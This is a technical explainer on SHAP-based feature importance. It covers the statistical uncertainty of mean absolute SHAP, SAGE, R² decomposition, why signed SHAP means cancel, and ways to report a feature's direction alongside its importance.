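The choice of rows to explain is only one source of variation. *φ-Table* (2025) also lists the background sample, the random draws inside the explanation method and the fitted model itself. The standard error above covers none of these three additional sources.

The choice of background rows can affect a feature's score as much as the choice of rows to explain. In the A + 10B model, if a share q of the background rows have B equal to 1, B's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5 + 9q. The true share of 5% gives 0.95. A random background of 100 rows could easily contain three such rows, for a score of 0.77, or eight, for a score of 1.22. The resulting standard error is 0.196, the same as from explaining only 100 rows. The error from the background shifts every SHAP value of B by the same amount, so explaining more rows, even a million, doesn't remove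 it.

Retraining the model can also change the ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini trained random forests on different samples of 3,000 rows from COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, and compared the forests' permutation importances. Although the models were about equally accurate, the order of the features was still uncertain with ten models.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) deals with uncertainty in the values at a tree's leaves. It compares two features under the same set of leaf values because the extremes of their separate intervals may come from different leaf values, which could not occur together. The t-test compares features in the same rows for much the same reason. If some neighbouring features still cannot be ordered, an analyst may be able to sort the features into tiers, which is often enough.

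### Why noise makes irrelevant features look important

Suppose the random errors in SHAP values estimated by KernelSHAP or another sampling method are as likely to be positive as negative. The errors would cancel in a signed average, but they accumulate in mean absolute SHAP because it removes the signs before averaging.

For a feature whose true SHAP value is zero in every row, the estimate consists entirely of error. If the error ε is normal with standard deviation s, the average size of the estimate is

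E|ε| = s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80s

The feature therefore gets a score of about 0.80s however many rows are explained. With independent errors and 10,000 rows, the standard error of that score is only 0.006s, even though the score itself is wrong.

The bias is smaller for features with larger effects. The average absolute estimate is about 17% too high if the true SHAP value is s, but less than 1% too high if it is 2s. Noise therefore distorts the bottom of the ranking most, where analysts decide which features to discard. With s = 0.05, an irrelevant feature scores 0.040 and would outrank a feature whose true SHAP value is 0.030 in every row and whose estimates have little noise.

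Some estimators give exactly zero for a feature that the model ignores, because they run the model with and without the feature on the same background rows and every difference is zero. KernelSHAP's regression doesn't always give zero, because it can attribute a small effect to the ignored feature that actually comes from interactions among other features.

The direct remedy is to use more feature subsets for each row. Using four times as many roughly halves s, and with it the score of an irrelevant feature. An analyst with a fixed number of model evaluations may therefore do better to explain fewer rows more accurately.

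We can also measure how much noise inflates mean absolute SHAP by explaining each row twice with different random seeds. We multiply the sign from one run by the estimate from the other, then average over rows. For an irrelevant feature, the two runs' errors are unrelated, so this average tends to zero. For other features it is somewhat too low, because the first run sometimes gets the sign wrong. Mean absolute SHAP is too high on average, so the true value should lie between the two, apart from sampling error. For example, if the true SHAP value is s in every row and the errors are normal with standard deviation s, the two averages would be about 0.68s and 1.17s.

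*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) introduces StableSHAP, an algorithm that samples where the results could still change the ranking, and continues until it can identify a prediction's top features with a chosen error rate. For one person in the Adult census data, marital status led by such a wide margin that the algorithm stopped sampling it after the initial 100 samples and concentrated on features that were closer in importance. The guarantee applies to the ranking for a single prediction, so it doesn't remove the bias from a global average.

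### Confidence intervals for the population

Whitehouse and colleagues tackle a harder version of the problem. They want a confidence interval for mean absolute SHAP when the function to explain is itself unknown. Their target is the population regression, the true average outcome among all cases with given feature values:

μ₀(x) = E[Y | X = x]

The analyst doesn't observe this function, so they have to estimate it from data and then estimate its SHAP values. Errors in both steps carry over into the score.

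Statisticians usually handle such errors by working out how a small error in the estimated function would change the final answer, then subtracting that effect. This requires |φ| to have a slope, but it has none at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1. An error in either direction there raises |φ|, so no linear correction can cancel it. This wouldn't matter if no SHAP values were near zero, but a feature may well be irrelevant for part of the population and have SHAP values near zero there.

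The solution is to round off the corner by replacing |φ| with

|φ| × tanh(β|φ|)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that is close to zero for small inputs and close to 1 for large ones. With β = 10, a SHAP value of 0.5 stays at almost exactly 0.5, a value of 0.1 becomes 0.076 and a value of 0.01 becomes 0.001. The new curve has a slope everywhere, including at zero, where it is flat.

A larger β brings the curve closer to the V but also makes it bend more sharply, which magnifies errors in the estimated SHAP values. Whitehouse and colleagues show that if the SHAP values don't bunch up too much around zero, β must grow with the sample size n, faster than n^(1/4) but slower than n^(1/2). The error from smoothing then vanishes quickly enough for the interval to be valid for the original score.

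Two corrections remove the remaining first-order bias. One adjusts for errors in the estimated SHAP values, and the other uses the gap between actual outcomes and predictions to adjust for errors in the estimated regression. Interventional SHAP compares an explained row with a background row, so each calculation uses a pair of rows, and the final estimate averages over all pairs. In large samples this estimate is approximately normally distributed, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a feature is irrelevant for every row, the estimated variance shrinks to zero and the argument for normality fails. Setting a minimum variance keeps the interval valid but makes it wider.

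The method requires the error in the estimated SHAP values to shrink faster than n^(−3/8), which means falling to a tenth with each 460-fold increase in the sample. For mean squared SHAP, whose curve has no corner, it would be enough for the error to fall to a tenth with each 10,000-fold increase. The theory also requires that every combination of features the interventional rule creates could occur in the population. This excludes data on age and height, for example, if the rule can pair a toddler's age with a height of two metres.

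In simulations with five features, the mean squared error of Whitehouse and colleagues' de-biased method for learning SHAP values fell from 0.681 with 500 training rows to 0.141 with 20,000. The error of a naive method fell from 1.745 to 0.288, but that method was also at a disadvantage because it used only half the data for each step. These experiments tested the learned SHAP values, not the intervals, so it remains unclear how many rows the intervals need in practice.

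As with the choice of value function, the choice between this interval and the simple one depends on the purpose. A bank auditing its own credit model has a fixed, known model, so SD/√n is enough if the SHAP values are exact. A researcher who wants to know how genes relate to disease needs the population version, because a fitted Lasso may give no weight to a gene that matters in the population regression.

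### Choosing representative rows

Random sampling is inefficient because it may select too many rows of one kind and too few of another. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) propose selecting rows more carefully, an approach they call "compress then explain".

Baniecki and colleagues select the rows by kernel thinning, a method for finding a small subset with nearly the same averages as the full data. The mismatch is the largest gap between a function's average over the subset and its average over the full data, for any function in a broad class of smooth functions. This suits SHAP because v(S) under the interventional rule is an average of model outputs over background rows. They prove that the error in v(S) is at most a constant times the mismatch, where the constant depends on how large the model's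 outputs can be.

The version of thinning tested reduces n rows to about √n. On neural networks for five datasets, thinned samples gave SHAP and SAGE estimates with 20–45% less average error than random samples of the same size, measured against explanations based on the full validation data. The results also varied about half as much between runs. Across more than 50 datasets, random sampling often needed two to three times as many rows to match the error of thinning.

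Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second on a personal computer. KernelSHAP took 30 minutes to explain about 9,000 rows with 128 background rows, and about 60 times as long with the full background.

Baniecki and colleagues also tried k-medoids clustering, which picks a central row from each cluster. They found it often led to larger errors than thinning and didn't consistently represent the data better than random sampling. This is some reason to doubt the SHAP documentation's advice to summarise the background by k-means, although the library's k-means summary weights each centre by the size of its cluster.

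Most of these gains come from compressing the background. In their SAGE tests, Baniecki and colleagues compressed the explained rows too, and the average advantage over random sampling was smaller. Thinned rows are also not an independent random sample, so SD/√n no longer gives a valid standard error for the ranking. Categorical features are another problem because the method's standard kernel treats them as numbers. For a slow model, thinning the background and drawing the explained rows at random is a sensible compromise, though boosted trees of ordinary depth rarely need either step.

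### SAGE: one calculation for the whole dataset

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) does away with individual explanations. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy over the whole dataset. The payoff for a set of known features S is the reduction in the average loss:

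v(S) = E[ℓ(average prediction, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X), Y)]

Here ℓ is a loss function such as squared error, Y is the true outcome, and f_S(X) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley share of this payoff, so the values sum to the model's total reduction in loss compared with always predicting the average.

The sampling algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random row with its true outcome, and put the features in a random order.
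2. Start from the average prediction and compute its loss.
3. Reveal the row's features one at a time. After each, fill in the unknown features from background rows, average the model's predictions and compute the new loss.
4. Credit each feature with the drop in loss that followed when the algorithm revealed it.
5. Repeat with new rows and orders, and average the credits for each feature.

The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest estimates.

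With 30 features and 100 background rows, one repetition of SAGE takes 3,000 model evaluations, whereas KernelSHAP with its default settings needs 210,800 to explain one row. A single random order is too noisy to explain one prediction, but SAGE keeps the signs, so errors from different rows cancel in the average. This would not work for mean absolute SHAP, because taking the absolute value of each row's result before averaging would turn the noise into bias.

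By linearity, averaging every row's SHAP values for the loss would give the same answer. Covert and colleagues compared the two methods and found that averaging individual explanations took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations. They acknowledge that the size of this gap depends on running each individual explanation until it is accurate. Rougher explanations would have narrowed the gap but would have been useless for explaining single predictions.

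### Accuracy and output size are different questions

SAGE measures how much a feature improves the model's predictions, while mean absolute SHAP measures how far the feature moves them, so SAGE is not a faster way to compute mean absolute SHAP.

Suppose two independent features each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true outcome is the first feature, but a badly trained model outputs their sum. Both features move the output by 1 in every row, so both have a mean absolute SHAP of 1. Under squared error, always predicting the average gives a loss of 1. Knowing only the first feature reduces the loss to 0, knowing only the second raises it to 2, and knowing both gives a loss of 1. Averaging each feature's reduction in loss over the two orders in which they can be added gives SAGE values of +1 for the first and −1 for the second, correctly showing that the second feature makes the model's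 predictions worse.

This makes SAGE useful for monitoring. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a bank-marketing dataset, the SAGE value of month fell well below its value in the clean data. But the scores depend on the loss and, for a loss such as cross-entropy, on the model's calibration.

They also tested how well the total importance of a set of features predicted the performance of a model retrained on that set. Across five datasets, SAGE was the best method or close to it, though the margins were often small. On the bank data, its correlation was 0.994, against 0.992 for permutation importance. The test didn't include mean absolute SHAP, so the results don't show whether it or SAGE is better for selecting features.

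An analyst who cares about output size can still use SAGE's algorithm by replacing the true outcomes with the model's own predictions and using squared error. The scores then divide up the variance of the model's output. In the A + 10B model, they are 0.25 for A and 4.75 for B, the same as mean squared SHAP, but the two measures can differ for models with interactions or dependent features. If squared units are acceptable, this use of SAGE is probably the best way to rank features globally by output size without explaining rows individually.

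### Splitting R² exactly in boosted trees

*qshap* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents software for R and Python that splits a boosted-tree model's R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, among its features without random sampling. The software supports XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

The method relies on expanding the squared error:

(y − m)² = y² − 2ym + m²

The first term doesn't depend on the features. In the second, the prediction m appears on its own, so ordinary SHAP values are enough. Only the third needs a new calculation, the Shapley values of the squared prediction. For each feature j, this gives

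R² share = (1/Q) × Σ (2yᵢ T₁ᵢⱼ − T₂ᵢⱼ)

where Q is the total squared deviation of the outcomes from their mean, T₁ᵢⱼ is the feature's SHAP value in row i, and T₂ᵢⱼ is its Shapley value for the squared prediction.

Squaring the sum of hundreds of trees would create a term for every pair of trees. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by working through the trees in the order they were trained. Each boosted tree is trained to reduce the errors left by earlier trees, so the method can compute how much each tree reduces the squared error and add up the results. Within a tree, the general algorithm still has to process pairs of leaves, and its running time per row is proportional to L² × D² for L leaves and depth D.

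CatBoost's default trees allow a much faster method because all nodes at the same depth use the same split. Two rows that reach the same leaf have passed and failed the same splits, so their T₁ and T₂ values are identical, and the software needs at most one calculation per leaf, however many rows there are. In tests with 100 trees of depth 6 and 100 features on one core of an Apple M1 laptop, the running time rose only from 0.09 to 0.14 seconds as the data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 rows. The new algorithm was between 26.5 and 590.9 times as fast as the original, and the results agreed to within rounding error.

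Jiang and colleagues trained an XGBoost model with 50 trees of depth 2 on California house prices. Its R² was 0.765, of which median income accounted for 0.466, ocean proximity for 0.115, longitude for 0.067 and latitude for 0.059. These shares of R² are easier to interpret than average absolute SHAP values in dollars, because they show how much each feature contributes to the model's fit.

The example used the same rows for training and for calculating R², so a feature that helped the model memorise noise would also have received credit. Held-out rows would better show which features help with new cases. The method also uses path-dependent SHAP, so the arrangement of the trees can affect the shares. It applies only to squared error, so SAGE is more suitable for a classifier judged by log loss.

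## Why do the signs disappear when SHAP values are averaged?

SAGE ranks features by averaging signed credits, but the same approach fails for ordinary SHAP values. If we average them with their signs over the same population that supplies the background data, every feature scores zero, whatever the model. Taking absolute values before averaging gives a usable ranking but discards the signs.

### Two meanings of "sign"

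The sign of a SHAP value shows whether a feature raised or lowered one prediction relative to the average. But people who ask about a feature's sign often want to know its direction, meaning whether larger values of the feature raise the output.

Even in a linear model, the sign of most of a feature's SHAP values can differ from the direction of its effect. In the A + 10B model, a larger B always raises the score, but B's SHAP value is negative in 95% of rows because B is 0 in those rows, below its average of 0.05. An analyst who went by the most common sign would wrongly conclude that a larger B lowers the score.

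Interactions between features cause a subtler problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a doctor using a model of heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the younger patient were older. But Günther and colleagues show a case where the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, while the patient's predicted risk falls if only age increases.

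A small model shows how this can happen. Half of patients are old, and 10% carry a genetic variant that is unrelated to age. Young patients have a risk score of 0, old patients without the variant score 10, and old carriers score −2. The average score is 4.4. For an old carrier, learning age before the variant raises the expected score by 4.4, because most old patients have high scores. Learning age after the variant lowers it by 1. The SHAP value for age is the average of these two changes, +1.7, even though being old lowers this patient's score. For a young carrier, the SHAP value for age is −1.7. If a young carrier became old, the SHAP value for age would therefore rise by 3.4, but the SHAP value for the variant would fall by 5.4, so the prediction would fall by 2.

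This cannot happen if the model is a sum of functions that each use only one feature. As Günther and colleagues explain, each SHAP value then depends only on its own feature, and differences between SHAP values exactly match the changes in the prediction.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. If the model could be any neural network of reasonable size, no rule that uses a feature's SHAP value for one row to predict whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, since the rule has to work for every model in the class, and it doesn't show that the prediction is usually wrong for the models people train. However, the paper also reports failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

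### Why every signed mean is zero

A row's SHAP values sum to its prediction minus the average prediction, a property called efficiency. These differences average to zero across rows, so the features' mean signed SHAP values must sum to zero, and in fact each feature's mean is zero.

Suppose the explained rows and the background data come from the same distribution. Let g(S) be the value function v(S) averaged over the explained rows. Shapley's formula only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so we can average v first and apply the formula afterwards. The signed mean of feature i is

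Φᵢ = Σ w(S) × ( g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S) )

where w(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

Under the observational rule, v(S) is the average prediction among rows that share the known values. The average of these group averages, weighted by group size, is the overall average prediction. In the A + 10B model, the average score is 10.5 when B is 1 and 0.5 when B is 0, so the overall average is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1. Since g(S) is the same for every S, every difference in the formula is zero, and Φᵢ = 0.

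Under the interventional rule, the differences need not be zero, but they cancel. Suppose half of patients have both fever and cough, the other half have neither, and the risk is 80 with both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The average risk is 40. When we know only the fever, the rule combines each patient's fever status with the cough status of a random patient. Only a quarter of these combinations include both symptoms, so g falls to 20. Adding the cough brings it back to 40. Fever therefore contributes −20 on average when it comes first and +20 when it comes second.

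To prove that this happens in every model, write x for a random explained row and b for an independent background row. Then

g(S) = average of f(x_S, b_rest)

Since x and b come from the same distribution, swapping them leaves the average unchanged. After the swap, the features in S come from the background row and all the others from the explained row, which is what the rule does when the others are the known features. Writing Sᶜ for the complement of S, the set of all features outside it, we have

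g(S) = g(Sᶜ)

Now take any S that leaves out i, and let T contain all the other features except i. The complement of T is S ∪ {i}, and the complement of T ∪ {i} is S. Therefore

g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T) = g(S) − g(S ∪ {i})

T has M − 1 − |S| members. Substituting this into the weight formula only swaps the two factorials in the numerator, so w(T) = w(S). The term for T is therefore the negative of the term for S. Replacing every S with its T covers the same sets in a different order, so Φᵢ = −Φᵢ, and Φᵢ is zero. The proof doesn't require independent features or a particular kind of model.

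We can also see the cancellation in pairs of rows. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) shows that SHAP values computed with many background rows are the average of those computed with each background row alone. If we explain a row where B is 1 against one where B is 0, B gets +10, and if we swap the rows, B gets −10. When the same table supplies both the explained rows and the background, every pair appears in both orders, so the signed means are exactly zero.

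The result for B in the running example is

0.05 × 9.5 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 − 0.475 = 0

Marzouk and colleagues analysed global SHAP values that are signed means. The proof also implies that these values are zero for every feature of every model under both the observational and interventional rules, so only their version with a single reference row can rank features.

### What absolute values discard

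Positive and negative SHAP values can cancel when averaged over a population, so to rank features we average their absolute values or squares instead. Both are the same for φ and −φ, so feature B gets the same score in the model A − 10B as in A + 10B. Similarly, the bar chart is the same whether we explain the probability that a borrower defaults or the probability that the borrower repays.

Splitting each bar into a positive and a negative part wouldn't recover the direction, because the signed mean is zero and the two parts are therefore always the same size. For B, each part is 0.475 in both A + 10B and A − 10B.

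### When the signed mean is not zero

Analysts often draw the explained rows and the background as separate random samples from the same population. The signed means are then close to zero and differ from it only because of sampling noise, so reading their signs as directions of effect can be misleading.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used signed means in this way. They studied 32,768 features found in the language model GPT-2 Small by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a neural network's internal activity into interpretable parts. They trained a logistic regression on these features to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then averaged the signed SHAP values over 2,000 held-out reviews, with 100 training reviews as background. To test the results, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2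 and measured how this changed the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

The signed means had a correlation of −0.05 with the measured effects, which is indistinguishable from zero. The regression's raw weights had a correlation of 0.41. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys directional information, and the proof shows why. For a linear model, a feature's signed mean is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average in the explained rows and in the background. Both samples came from random splits of the same dataset, so this difference was noise, and about 95% of its variance came from the small background sample. The sign of the difference was therefore close to random for each feature, regardless of the sign of the weight.

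The signed mean can be useful when the explained rows differ from the background rows. If we explain only a subgroup and use everyone as background, the features' signed means add up to the subgroup's average prediction minus the overall average. For example, if B is 1 in 20% of a subgroup, its signed mean there is 10 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5, so B accounts for 1.5 points of the difference in average score. But the sign still doesn't show the direction of the feature's effect, because a positive value can also mean that the subgroup has less of a feature that lowers the score.

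Researchers use this property to study fairness. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) describes a 2020 paper by Scott Lundberg that compares the signed means of two groups. *Explainability for fair machine learning*, by Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), makes the same comparison by multiplying each person's prediction by a positive or negative weight that depends on the person's group, then averaging the resulting SHAP values. Each feature's score is then one group's signed mean minus the other's, so the scores sum to the gap between the groups' average predictions.

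Begley and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The gap between men and women was 0.193. When they retrained the model so that it no longer used sex, the score for sex fell to zero, but the scores for marital status and relationship rose, and the gap fell only to 0.184. Someone who checked only the score for sex would have missed almost all of the remaining gap.

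A shifted test set works the same way as a subgroup. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) gives an example with the model xz + y + z. Each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both the old and the new data, but in different combinations, and the average prediction falls by 1. If we explain the new rows with the old rows as background, interventional SHAP gives signed means of −0.5 for x, 0 for y and −0.5 for z. So a feature can have a nonzero signed mean even when its own distribution hasn't changed.

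A single reference row as the background also prevents the cancellation. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. The sign of the mean then depends on the reference row as well as the model. In the A + 10B model, B's signed mean is +0.5 with a reference row where B is 0, but −9.5 with one where B is 1. A reference row of feature averages makes the signed means zero again for a linear model, but not generally for other models.

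Path-dependent TreeSHAP is an exception even when the explained rows are exactly the training data, because its value function depends on how the tree is arranged. Take the earlier case where half of patients have a fever, half have a cough and 40% have both, with a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for the rest. If the tree splits on fever first, the averages are

| What is known | g(S) |
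|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 32 |
| Fever only | 32 |
| Cough only | 20 |
| Both symptoms | 32 |

Fever's signed mean is therefore ½(32 − 32) + ½(32 − 20) = +6, and cough's is −6. Yet neither symptom ever lowers the predicted risk. A tree that splits on cough first makes the same predictions but swaps the two means. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) report a related effect in a random forest trained on drug-use data. TreeSHAP gave more credit to the most predictive feature than the interventional rule did, which they attribute to trees splitting on such features first.

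### Weighting by the true label

Another kind of signed average works even when the explained rows and the background share a distribution. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, explain the probability that a classifier gives to each row's true class. For a positive case this is p, and for a negative case it is 1 − p. SHAP values for negative cases therefore change sign, and the global score is

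Φᵢ = average of φᵢ in positive cases and −φᵢ in negative cases

A feature has a positive score if it tends to push predictions towards the correct class. The scores don't have to cancel, because the true label stays with the explained row. If we swap that row with a background row, the label changes too, and we may be explaining a different output.

Suppose a model has one feature, which is 1 in half the rows and 0 in the rest. The model predicts 0.8 when the feature is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0, and both probabilities are correct. The SHAP values are +0.3 and −0.3, so the signed mean is zero. But the SHAP value points toward the true label in 80% of rows, so the label-weighted score is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18.

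This score is a gain in accuracy if we draw each predicted label at random with the model's probability. With the feature, these predictions are correct 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Using the model's output for an unrelated row gives 50%, so the feature adds 18 percentage points. With several features, the scores sum to the total gain.

The score doesn't show whether larger feature values raise or lower the output. If the feature lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 in both the model and the data, it would still score 0.18. A negative score means that, on average, the feature moves predictions away from the labels.

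Even as a measure of accuracy, the score can mislead under the interventional rule. Frye and colleagues constructed data whose features can be thought of as disease severity and treatment intensity, and whose outcome can be thought of as death. Patients with severe disease get more treatment, so treated patients die more often, although treatment slightly reduces the risk at each level of severity. A decision tree reproduced these risks exactly, yet treatment got a negative score because the tree correctly lowered the predicted risk for treated patients, who still died more often than average.

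With the observational rule, both features had positive scores. In a separate test on the drug-use data, Frye and colleagues trained a new random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features. The observational scores agreed with the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature. So the observational version is the better guide to what a feature contributes to prediction, though it can credit a feature that the model doesn't use.

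### Three features with the same score

Very different effects can produce the same mean absolute SHAP value. Suppose three independent features each take the values 1 to 4 equally often. The output rises steadily with the first feature. The second has a U-shaped effect, as body temperature might in a model of medical risk, because both low and high temperatures are dangerous. The third raises the output in one group and lowers it in another group of the same size. The table shows their SHAP values.

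| Feature value | Steadily increasing | U-shaped | Reversing, group 1 | Reversing, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | +1.5 | +1 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

All three features have a mean absolute SHAP of 1 and a signed mean of 0, but only the first always moves the output in the same direction as it increases. The second feature's direction depends on which half of its range it is in, and the third's depends on the group. The third feature's effect on the output is twice the change in its SHAP value, because SHAP splits the credit for the interaction between it and the feature that records the group. Raising the third feature from 1 to 4 changes its SHAP value by only 3 in each group, but changes the output by +6 in group 1 and −6 in group 2.

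A feature with a U-shaped effect can even outrank one with a clear direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *φ-Table* with a model that adds multiples of X₁² and X₂, two independent features being X₁ and X₂. If both multiples are 1 and both features follow a standard normal distribution, the mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.97 for X₁ and 0.80 for X₂. Yet the best linear fit to the output has a slope of 0 for X₁ and 1 for X₂.

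## How can direction be reported alongside importance?

Mean absolute SHAP gives each feature a single number with no sign, so direction has to be reported alongside it. The options range from plots that show every explained row to a single sign per feature. More compressed summaries are quicker to read but misreport more kinds of effect.

### Plots that keep every row

A beeswarm plot has one line per feature and one dot per explained row. A dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the feature's value, usually from blue (low) to red (high). If the output rises steadily with a feature, the blue dots lie on the left and the red ones on the right. If the effect is U-shaped, the blue and red dots both lie on the right and the middle colours on the left. If the effect reverses between groups, both colours appear at both ends.

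A dependence plot charts a single feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. The same three effects then look like a rising line, a U and an X. Under the interventional rule, dots at the same feature value but different heights are a sign of interactions, and colouring the dots by another feature can show which feature is responsible.

Keeping the rows separate preserves some information about direction that averaging destroys. In their GPT-2 study, Xie and Al-Moubayed also removed features one at a time from 100 film reviews and measured how GPT-2's output changed. Among the features active in a review, that review's own SHAP values correlated with the measured effects at +0.14 on average, compared with −0.31 for the signed means. A correlation of 0.14 is weak, partly because the SHAP values explained a logistic regression trained on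 GPT-2's features, not GPT-2 itself.

The main drawback of plots is the time they take to read. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) argue that studying a plot for every feature is too burdensome with hundreds of features, and that comparing plots is hard even with a few. A model with 300 features has 300 dependence plots, or 89,700 if we colour each one by every other feature in turn. Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used rankings by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work, though several knew the rankings could mislead.

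### One correlation per feature

A much shorter summary is the correlation, across rows, between a feature's value and its SHAP value. In the A + 10B model, this correlation is +1 for both features, so it gives the right direction for B even though 95% of B's SHAP values are negative. Xie and Al-Moubayed report sign consistency, the share of rows whose SHAP values have the majority sign, as a secondary check, but the majority sign gives the wrong direction for B.

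The correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect, so we have to report it alongside importance. For a feature that is always 0 or 1, we can do better by subtracting the average SHAP value at 0 from the average at 1. For B this gives 9.5 − (−0.5) = 10, which is exactly its effect on the score.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, report this correlation as a measure of direction. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. They used a small neural network to predict how reliably a reward model would judge a pair of responses from its training data, then explained the network's predictions with SHAP values. For one dataset, the strongest single feature they list was the gap between the scores a user gave the two responses, which had a correlation of +0.98. A flag for safety violations had a correlation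 of +0.99, but it applied to only 0.57% of pairs and its mean absolute SHAP value rounded to zero.

If the model's output never falls when a feature rises, the correlation cannot have the wrong sign. This holds under the interventional rule even when features interact or depend on one another, provided the same rows serve as background and explained rows. To see why, explain row x against a single background row b. Each term in Shapley's formula changes feature j from bⱼ to xⱼ and leaves the other features alone, so the SHAP value cannot have the opposite sign to xⱼ − bⱼ. Therefore

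(xⱼ − bⱼ) × φⱼ(x; b) ≥ 0

where φⱼ(x; b) is the SHAP value of feature j for this pair of rows. Swapping the two rows reverses the sign of φⱼ, so averaging the left side over all pairs gives twice the average of xⱼφⱼ(x). The signed mean of φⱼ is zero, so the average of xⱼφⱼ(x) is the covariance between the feature and its SHAP value, which therefore cannot be negative.

For U-shaped effects, the sign of the correlation can depend entirely on which rows are in the data, even when the model treats the feature the same way. The earlier U-shaped feature has SHAP values of +1, −1, −1 and +1 at the values 1 to 4. If the four values are equally common, the correlation is 0. If their shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the SHAP values stay the same but the correlation becomes +0.4. If the shares are reversed, it becomes −0.4.

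Verhoeven and colleagues found an effect of roughly this shape. Reward models judged pairs more easily when the two responses differed strongly in emotion, in either direction, so the researchers fitted a quadratic curve to the SHAP values. A single correlation would mainly reflect which side of the curve had more pairs.

### Averages within subgroups

When an effect reverses between groups, we can average the SHAP values separately for low and high values of the feature within each group. This works only if we split the data by the feature that causes the reversal.

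Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records in which a young credit file raised the risk of default for people who used less than about 18% of their credit limit and lowered it for those who used more. For each applicant, they calculated how much the log odds of default changed when the age of the credit file was added to the rest of the record. Among applicants using more than half of their limit, the average change was −0.45 for files younger than four years and +0.25 for older ones. A traditional credit-scoring measure, which gives everyone in the same file-age group the same value, averaged +0.08 for the younger files and 0.00 for the older ones.

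Splitting by the right feature can still give the wrong direction if the background data include everyone. In the earlier model with a genetic variant, a carrier's risk score falls from 0 when young to −2 when old. But the SHAP value for age is −1.7 for young carriers and +1.7 for old ones, so age appears to raise their risk in the subgroup averages. Across all patients, the correlation between age and its SHAP value is 0.98, even though age lowers the score for the one patient in ten who carries the variant.

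The solution is to use the subgroup's own rows as the background too. The average score among carriers is −1, so the SHAP value for age becomes +1 for young carriers and −1 for old ones. The value for old carriers minus the value for young ones is now −2, which is the effect of age on a carrier's score. With everyone as background, the SHAP values for carriers partly reflect how age affects patients without the variant.

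Finding the right groups is harder than averaging within them. With 30 features, checking each one for reversals across groups defined by each of the other 29 requires 870 tests. Even if there were no real reversals, testing at the 5% level would flag about 44. An analyst who searches this way should confirm any reversals on rows not used in the search.

### Adding a regression to the ranking

Another approach is to report the sign of a regression coefficient for each important feature. *From interpretability to inference* (2019) proposes regressing the true outcome on the SHAP values to test which features matter, but warns that the coefficients don't show direction. The SHAP values already include the direction, so for a linear model that fits the data, every coefficient is 1 whether the feature raises or lowers the output. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), which applies the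 method to inflation, therefore takes each feature's sign from a separate regression of the outcome on the features themselves.

The φ-table of Kim and colleagues regresses the model's output on the features instead. The procedure is:

1. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP and keep the top few, five in their examples.
2. Rescale these features and the model's output to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
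3. Fit a linear regression of the output on the selected features.
4. Report each coefficient with a 95% interval, and call the direction ambiguous if the interval includes zero.
5. Report fidelity, the share of the output's variance that the regression reproduces.
6. Refit the regression on random resamples of the rows, and report how stable the coefficients are on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table below shows part of their result for a random forest that predicts Californian house prices. Fidelity was 0.765.

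| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Coefficient | 95% interval | Direction | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | Positive | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | Ambiguous | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | Negative | 0.980 |
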